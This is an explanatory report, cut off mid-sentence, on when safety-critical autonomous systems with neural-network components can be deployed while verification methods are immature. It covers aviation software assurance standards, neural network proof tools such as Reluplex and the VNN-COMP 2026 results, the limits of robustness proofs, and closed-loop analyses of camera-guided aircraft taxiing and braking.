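# When to deploy safety-critical autonomous systems while verification methods are still immature

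## What does verifying a learning-based system involve, and why is it hard?

Verification means checking, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its stated specification. Engineers have long verified the software in aircraft and nuclear power stations, and their methods have a very good record. Those methods are built on the assumption that a person wrote the software. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices now also use learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. For a driverless car, for example, engineers collect a great many labelled images instead of writing a description of a pedestrian. A training algorithm then adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

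A vehicle may perform well in trials and its maker may want to put it into service, but no accepted method can show that it fails rarely enough. While researchers work on such methods, companies and regulators have to decide whether to deploy the vehicle, perhaps with restrictions, or wait.

Whether a system is safe is a different question from whether the available evidence can show that it is. Safety depends on the machine and the places where it works. A car could be safer than any human driver on the day its makers finish it, but they might still need years to demonstrate that. Another car could pass every trial its makers thought of and still have a fault that none of the trials triggered. Whoever approves a car therefore has to judge its safety from evidence that may be incomplete.

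A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what real use needs. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes building the system correctly (verification) from building the right system (validation). Suppose the specification for a car is "stop for pedestrians on marked crossings", and the car always does. The car passes verification, but validation fails if people in that town mostly cross elsewhere.

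### How engineers assure ordinary software

Civil aviation has the most developed process and is the clearest example. Before detailed design, engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned, and grade the result by severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each grade with a failure-rate target, a ceiling on how often the failure may happen on average. The grade also determines how much rigour developers must apply to the software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines levels of rigour from A to E. The US standards body RTCA issued the current version in 2011.

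| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
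| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates made in the 1960s by the British authority certifying Concorde. The authority took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all system-caused accidents together. The authority then assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built this way have been acceptably safe in service. It also cautions that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however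 unlikely it is. The figure belongs to this aviation setting, so it would be a mistake to treat it as universal and apply it to a car.

These ceilings also apply only to hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. A program with an error in it repeats that error every time the same situation comes up. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for airborne software therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. Exhaustive testing can't replace that process because a complex system has too many states to test them all.

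An invented example, a low-fuel warning, shows how the process works. During the hazard assessment, engineers find that a crew could run short of fuel without knowing it, so they add a requirement to warn the crew. They then break the requirement down until it is exact enough to program: the lamp must light if the left tank or the right tank holds less than 500 kilograms. Goodloe calls such a requirement an "actionable specification" in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. It specifies what must be true at the end, given the conditions at the start, so anyone can also work out what would count as wrong behaviour.

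When a programmer writes a line of code, the developers record which requirement it implements. DO-178C requires them to trace these links in both directions, so that every requirement is implemented in code and, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) puts it, every line is there for a reason.

Engineers also derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code they exercised. For the most critical software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe summarises this as requiring tests to reach every entry and exit point and to make every decision, and every condition within a decision, take each of its possible outcomes. Three tests are enough for the fuel lamp: left tank low, right tank low, and neither low. If a line of code never runs during testing, either the engineers missed a test or a requirement, or the program contains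 behaviour that nobody asked for.

People gain confidence in the software by reading and understanding each link in this chain, from harm to requirement to code to test, without measuring how often the software fails.

### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Hazard analysis still mostly works for learning-based systems, since people can work out what happens if a car fails to detect a pedestrian. Writing the specification is harder, because "recognise a pedestrian" is not actionable and nobody knows how to make it so. The input is a grid of several million brightness values, and no formula over those values picks out the grids that contain a person, who may be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or half hidden by a van. The National Academies raise the same problem for recognising a car in an image and find no clear answer. In practice, engineers use example images as the specification,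 which is always incomplete because they cannot collect every possible image. This also makes testing harder, because a tester can judge a given photograph but has no general rule that gives the right answer for images outside the collection.

The lack of a clear specification is a problem with some tasks more than with neural networks themselves. Goodloe points to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can state what a learned version must do and check it. Goodloe advises using machine learning where such specifications exist. The advice is sound, but it rules out perception, which conventional programming handles badly and for which driverless cars most need learned components.

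Traceability also fails for a trained network. The code that runs the network is short and repeats simple operations such as multiplication and addition. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no engineer can point to a particular weight and name the requirement it serves. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that a trained network cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

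Code coverage fails in a different and more misleading way, because a network passes it easily. The network runs almost the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of the code. An inspector can therefore learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour from a full score. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as choosing test images until every artificial neuron has been active at least once, but Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful either.

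Dmitriev and colleagues argued that developers can meet the existing standards with a trained network, but only at Level D, where a failure has minor effects. They treated the network as a detailed design and argued that standard methods could meet every objective at that level, provided the network stops learning before it enters service. This is possible because the objectives that a network cannot meet begin to apply at Level C. Their result shows how little the standard requires of low-risk software, and it doesn't help developers verify a network whose mistakes could kill people.

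Road vehicles face the same problem. Their standard for the safety of electronic systems, ISO 26262, grades functions from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of the aviation letters), and relies on source code inspection and coverage measures. After workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

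The aviation industry has been trying to write a replacement since 2019, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers could not rely on the existing standards for AI. The new standard is still unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the document was still a draft on 2 October. The first issue will only go up to Level C, so developers will not be allowed to use it for functions that the hazard assessment puts at Level A or B.

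Goodloe considers licensing machines by test, as society licenses human drivers without tracing their neurons to requirements, but finds the idea premature. A person's licence rests on more than the exam. There are also minimum ages, sometimes years of apprenticeship, and mentors who weed out candidates who cannot cope when things go wrong. Nobody understands what those years contribute well enough to test a machine for it. An examiner can also assume that a person who handles forty junctions sensibly will handle the forty-first, but that assumption is in doubt for a neural network.

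### Failure rates and the conditions of use

If people cannot confirm that a network is correct by reading it, they have to measure how often it is wrong instead. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a rigorous development process and a numerical failure target for learned components. Such a target is new for software, and anyone setting one has to define carefully what the probability refers to.

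A network that has stopped learning is deterministic. The same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. The chance enters through the world, which supplies the images. Pai's definition, in slightly simpler notation, is

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which the network's output is wrong.

A failure rate is meaningful only with a description of the surroundings. Suppose a car's network misses pedestrians only when the sun is low behind them, and this happens in 1 out of 100,000 encounters in one city and 10 out of 100,000 in a sunnier city. The car's failure rate is ten times higher in the second city, even though the network is the same.

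A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which engineers have designed it to operate. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. A narrow domain makes evidence easier to gather because there are fewer conditions to sample. But the car must also detect when it is leaving the domain, and if it uses a learned component to detect fog, that component will sometimes be wrong too.

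Pai works through a modest safety target in detail, for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are looking out too, so a missed warning counts as minor and the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how component failures combine sets missed detections' share of that risk at 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which gives 2 in 10,000 per sign. The network gets 12 images in the time available, and further software confirms the sign if enough of them are positive, so the network can miss the sign in some images. Few safety functions have a much looser target. For a catastrophic failure the limit is a million times lower, and the testing needed to demonstrate it grows accordingly.

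Even a well-measured error rate holds only while operating conditions resemble the data used to measure it. A mismatch is usually called distribution shift. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install at one with very different patients, where previously rare cases are common and errors rise. Networks also learn to rely on accidental clues, as when one meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Roads pose a further problem because they are an open world, where new kinds of vehicle appear even within the system's stated domain.

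Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs and test it on examples held back from training. The test is informative only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in use, and the National Academies find that nobody can check this before deployment. Waiting for better methods will therefore provide only some of the missing evidence, because some of it comes only from use.

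### The safety case

Since no single test settles the matter, developers put what they have into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. For an imaginary campus shuttle, a very short one might read:

- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus loop, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h.
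- Argument: at that speed it can stop within the distance at which it detects a pedestrian.
- Evidence: braking tests on wet and dry surfaces, and 10,000 staged encounters in which it detected the pedestrian 9,990 times.

A reviewer could assess the brakes with little trouble, but the detection figure is harder to judge. Whether ten misses are few enough depends on how often people step in front of the shuttle and whether anything else would stop it. The reviewer would also want to know who the pedestrians in the staged encounters were and whether they were carrying anything, such as an umbrella.

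## What can mathematical proofs about neural networks establish?

The shuttle's 10,000 staged encounters were only a sample, and the next pedestrian might be unlike any of them. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. To get one, an engineer gives a proof tool a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs S. The verification query is then:

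Is f(x) in S for every x in X?

The tool may prove that the answer is yes, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is unsafe), or run out of time, which leaves the question open. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is much harder to check, so confidence in it depends heavily on whether the tool is correct.

### A network small enough to check by hand

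Most of the networks that researchers verify use an operation called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. This is true because the network computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in that range. But x can take infinitely many values, so a tool can't prove the property by testing them all.

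The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a range of values through the network one step at a time. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the property. This doesn't disprove the property either, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x, and y could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

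One remedy is to split the problem at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so again y is at most 1. The two cases cover every x, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For inputs between −1 and 1, the line runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end:

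ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding these gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel, so a single calculation proves the property without splitting.

The lines overestimate the output at some points. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the bound is still 1. That does no harm here, but in a network with many layers, overestimates in one layer widen the ranges in the next, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. If so, the tool picks a ReLU, splits it into its two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting the cases whose bounds don't yet prove the property. Calculating bounds through the layers is called bound propagation, and combining it with splitting is called branch-and-bound.

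### Why the number of cases can double

Sometimes the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative. The ReLU then always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so the tool doesn't need to split it into cases. If the input could fall on either side of zero, the ReLU is undecided and has two cases. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

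Many combinations are impossible. In the hand-worked network, both ReLUs can't be active together, because x and −x can't both be positive. A good tool rules out huge groups of combinations at once, but no known method does so efficiently for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

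Katz and colleagues' proof builds logic out of ReLUs. If the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". By combining such expressions, they could turn any puzzle of a famously hard type into a question about a network. This result concerns the worst case, though, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier to verify.

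### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 artificial neurons between input and output. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extended this to networks with 300 ReLUs, a type of activation function. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a network is such a system apart from its activation functions.

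Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. During the search for a counterexample, their values may temporarily break the ReLU rule, and the tool repairs them as it goes. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once the tool had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the rest.

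Reluplex's developers tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Goodloe recommends as a suitable use of machine learning. The original design used a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Engineers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a wrong output in a situation that falls between the simulated ones.

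The table gives a selection of the results, with the total computing time for each property.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
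| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": repeat it or give "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |

The counterexample for the "weak left" property confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples reflected the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers later judged acceptable. It took human judgement to recognise that the property these networks failed was stricter than necessary.

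### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which thirteen tools competed on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related problems.

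A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it gave no answer. It lost 150 points for an incorrect result, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. These four tools had the highest totals:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
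| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |

The best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and run on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. Vibecheck was new, and an AI system wrote most of its code. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

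α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but that doesn't mean it could verify 94% of the networks that industry might want to use. Almost a third of the instances came from a single benchmark about classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set by training). Without that benchmark, the share falls to 91%. Participants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24.

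Some proposers made their benchmarks harder by removing the easy instances. One chose 60 image problems of widely varying difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Another benchmark tested whether networks that recognise German road signs keep giving the same answer when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved for any instance that the answer stays the same.

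### When the tool is wrong

A verification tool is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. Without soundness, a proof is no better than an opinion, which is why the penalty for mistakes is so heavy. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
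| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and searching, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. Still, ACT and nnenum both incurred penalties on the ACAS Xu networks, which are small and have been studied for nine years.

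The count could also be too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can only detect a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points.

On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the verification tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while another tool, α,β-CROWN, managed 123. That could be an advance, but on another image benchmark ACT solved only 49 of 200 instances, against 160 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark may also fail to expose unsound tools, as its proposers warn, because they removed most instances with counterexamples. Somebody needs to check ACT's proofs independently before anyone relies on them.

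Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using the same kind of construction as Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark. The other includes problems with hidden counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from it.

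Rounding is a subtler source of error, because proof methods usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers store most numbers approximately. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Suppose a property requires an output to be at most 1.5, and the true maximum is 1.50000001. A rounding error could lower the verification tool's computed bound to 1.5, and the tool would wrongly report the property as proved. The computer in the aircraft or car also rounds, and may do the operations in a different order, so a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not quite hold for the installed one.

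Katz and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so they used rounded arithmetic, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it grew too large. These checks made errors less likely but did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not claim the same for graphics processors.

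Rounding can even make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfied it only to within 0.0001, the tool wasn't penalized, but its answer couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

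A better safeguard would be for each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program could check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the competition's organisers still list it as a long-term goal.

### What the proofs are about

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The properties differ just as much.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What a proof establishes | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
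|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is appropriate throughout a range of encounters | 139 of 186 (the other 47 have counterexamples) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label for one image survives tiny changes to its pixels | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label for one image survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

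A tool can prove something about a very large network such as VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, but none of the 18 properties specified for VGG-16 describes what it should do with a new photograph.

The vision transformers are much smaller than those in practical use because their proposers cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. They label only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The proofs allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Digital images normally store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this is the smallest change possible in such an image. A network that mislabels about 40% of images is unfit to control a car, even if many of its labels are proved to stay the same under so small a change.

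### Why "locally robust" does not mean "safe"

The VGG-16 and transformer proofs concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input changes the network's decision. Katz and colleagues count a change as small if no input value changes by more than a number δ. At one of the five points they tested on an ACAS Xu network, changes within δ = 0.025 could not alter the advice, but changes within δ = 0.05 could. The tolerable change can differ from point to point, so engineers would have to set an acceptable δ for each.

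Robustness has some value for safety, but a robust network is not necessarily safe. An attacker may alter an image slightly to cause a mistake, and sensors add noise. A proof shows that no change within the limit will cause a mistake, while a test can only try some of the possible changes.

Robustness means only that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, so it is useful only when the original answer is right. A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust, and a tool could prove this almost instantly, but a car that relied on it would hit pedestrians.

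Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained to make such proofs possible. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255, labelled 84% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66% using α,β-CROWN. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Engineers who want proofs for larger changes may therefore have to accept a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

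Those percentages also apply only to the test images. A camera on a moving car constantly produces new images, and almost none of them will be within 8/255 of a photograph in the test set. A pedestrian opening an umbrella, fog, and the low sun in the example of the two cities all change thousands of pixels by far more than that. The proof doesn't cover these changes unless the set X includes them, and nobody knows how to describe all the images that contain a pedestrian.

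Some benchmarks try to make the changes more realistic. One covers small movements of a camera indoors, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. Another approach puts a second network in front of the one under test to generate images from a few meaningful numbers. For an aircraft taxiing by camera, these are its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then cover whole ranges of positions instead of individual photographs. However, the proof applies only to images the second network generates, and the real camera may produce others.

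### Where proofs do cover safety properties

Pixel robustness is a weak property, but proofs about networks can also establish safety properties, as they do for ACAS Xu. When the other aircraft is directly ahead, "clear of conflict" is dangerous advice, and the proof shows that the network never gives it anywhere in the specified range of distances, angles and speeds. The proof is possible partly because the network is small. It is useful because each input is a physical quantity, so engineers can state a dangerous situation as a range of numbers, which they cannot do with 150,528 colour values.

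Other small controllers have the same advantage. One benchmark uses common control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. A network known as a safety certificate marks some of those states as safe. A verification tool has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rules, and that a system starting in a marked state never leaves the marked region. Both properties must hold over the entire range of states, not just near a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

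Another benchmark uses a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The researchers trained the controller alongside a function similar to a measure of energy. If the function's value always falls as the drone moves, the drone will settle where it should. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

These results are much stronger than pixel robustness, but each relies on assumptions about the world outside the controller. To make the drone problem manageable, the researchers approximated the drone's motion with another neural network. The proof applies to that approximation, so a gust of wind that the approximation leaves out could still push the real drone off course.

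The ACAS Xu proofs do not establish that the five input numbers are accurate. If a sensor reports that the other aircraft is two kilometres away when it is one kilometre away, the network gives advice suited to the larger distance. The proofs also do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work. To answer it, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft and its sensors.

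## Can a system be safe when its learned parts are unproved?

The ACAS Xu proofs leave out the aircraft and its sensors. Closed-loop analysis covers the whole cycle, in which the controls act on the network's output, the aircraft moves, and the sensors' new measurements become the network's next input.

Verifying a neural network is hardest when its input comes from a camera. Engineers can avoid analyzing the network by assuming it could output anything and calculating which outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. They then need evidence that the network's errors usually stay within those limits, and a fallback that takes over when they don't.

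### Which errors can the vehicle survive?

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

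The researchers divided the taxiway into three strips, with the middle one reaching 2.7 metres either side of the line. They also divided headings into left, roughly straight and right, with the boundaries at about 12 degrees. They first checked the controller with perfect perception and found no way for the aircraft to break either limit, so any failure had to start with a perception error.

Next they allowed the network's output to be wrong in any way. A program worked backwards from every possible failure to the outputs that would make it unavoidable, and ruled those outputs out. The remaining outputs define the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network that still keeps the aircraft within its limits. The table gives some of the results, which are mirrored on the left.

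| True position and heading | Commands that keep the aircraft within its limits |
|---|---|
| Middle strip, straight | Any |
| Middle strip, pointing right | Left or straight |
| Right strip, straight | Left or straight |
| Right strip, pointing right | Left only |

The network can be wrong and still satisfy this assumption. Suppose the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right, so that only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. If the network estimates that it is in the middle strip pointing right, the position is wrong, but the controller still turns left. If the network estimates that it is in the middle strip pointing straight, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Both count as mistakes in an ordinary accuracy score, although only the second is dangerous.

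This partly provides the actionable specification that perception otherwise lacks, because engineers who know where the aircraft was when the camera took a picture can say which outputs would have been acceptable. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys similar methods based on "perception contracts", which specify how far an estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Network verification tools can't prove that a network meets such a contract, because the true position is not one of the network's inputs, so engineers have to compare the contract with data.

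Contracts can also help set the operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe work on automated landing in which researchers began with a wide set of conditions and kept shrinking it until the contract both fitted the data and kept the aircraft safe. The result was a range of ambient light and sun angles in which the system could land.

Leaving out the network keeps the analysis manageable. In the most detailed version of the taxiing model, the network had 303 possible outputs and the controller and aircraft together had 92,709 states, yet a laptop generated the assumption in 82 seconds. A much larger TaxiNet would not have increased that time. But the aircraft in the model jumps from one strip to the next and always responds to a command in the same way. The analysis also doesn't show whether TaxiNet satisfies the assumption.

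### How often does the assumption hold?

To find out, researchers can run the network on images for which they know the right answer and count its mistakes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 images. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Output: left | Output: straight | Output: right |
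|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for position, with five strips. They then replaced the camera and network with these percentages and used a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the aircraft would break a limit within a given number of steps.

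The published percentages are enough to work out the most dangerous case by hand. The aircraft is in the outermost strip on the right and pointing right, so it must turn left. In that strip, the network places the aircraft somewhere on the right 76% of the time, and the controller then turns left unless the network gives the heading as left (10.7%). The other 24% of the time the network places the aircraft in the middle, and the controller turns left only if the network gives the heading as right (51.6%). The chance of a left turn is therefore

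0.76 × 0.893 + 0.24 × 0.516 = 0.80

So the aircraft breaks a limit at the next step in one case out of five. The researchers point out that the network had trained mainly on aircraft following the centre line, where it performs best. It is much less accurate near the edge, where mistakes matter most.

The calculation also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. The model also treats each error as independent of the last, whereas a real aircraft that misjudges its position because of low sun will probably do so again in the next image.

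Researchers have since tried to get stronger results from the same amount of testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with proof, so that all the simulation time can go to situations the proofs don't cover. Its main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's makers guarantee its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's makers guarantee its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned component and no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

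Suppose the true distance is 40 metres, the radar gives 39 and the laser gives 41. The median of the three readings is then between 39 and 41 whatever the camera system outputs. Vin and colleagues proved this property of the median with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. As long as the radar and laser are working within their guarantees, nobody needs to verify the camera system, which is the learned component. The radar and laser met this condition in 35% of the simulated scenes, and the researchers tested the system on the other 65%.

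With the proofs, eight hours of simulation showed with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing the whole system without the proofs for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bound was 99.81% with the proofs and 99.61% without them, both at 99.9% confidence.

Even the improved figure of 94.59% allows the car to get too close in about one run out of 18. Some of that allowance comes from the brakes, which the researchers assumed would slow the car as required at least 99% of the time. Their method adds up the failure probabilities of the parts, so no amount of evidence about the sensors could have raised the overall figure above 99%. Adding is cautious because the result remains valid even if the brakes and sensors tend to fail together.

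The more serious limitation is that no neural network processed images in the braking example. The "camera" reading was the true distance plus a small random error. Vin and colleagues demonstrated a way of combining evidence, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality for future work. They also assumed the sensor guarantees and the share of scenes with snow or a narrow car in front.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, asked whether a result from one environment still holds in another. Their method has three steps:

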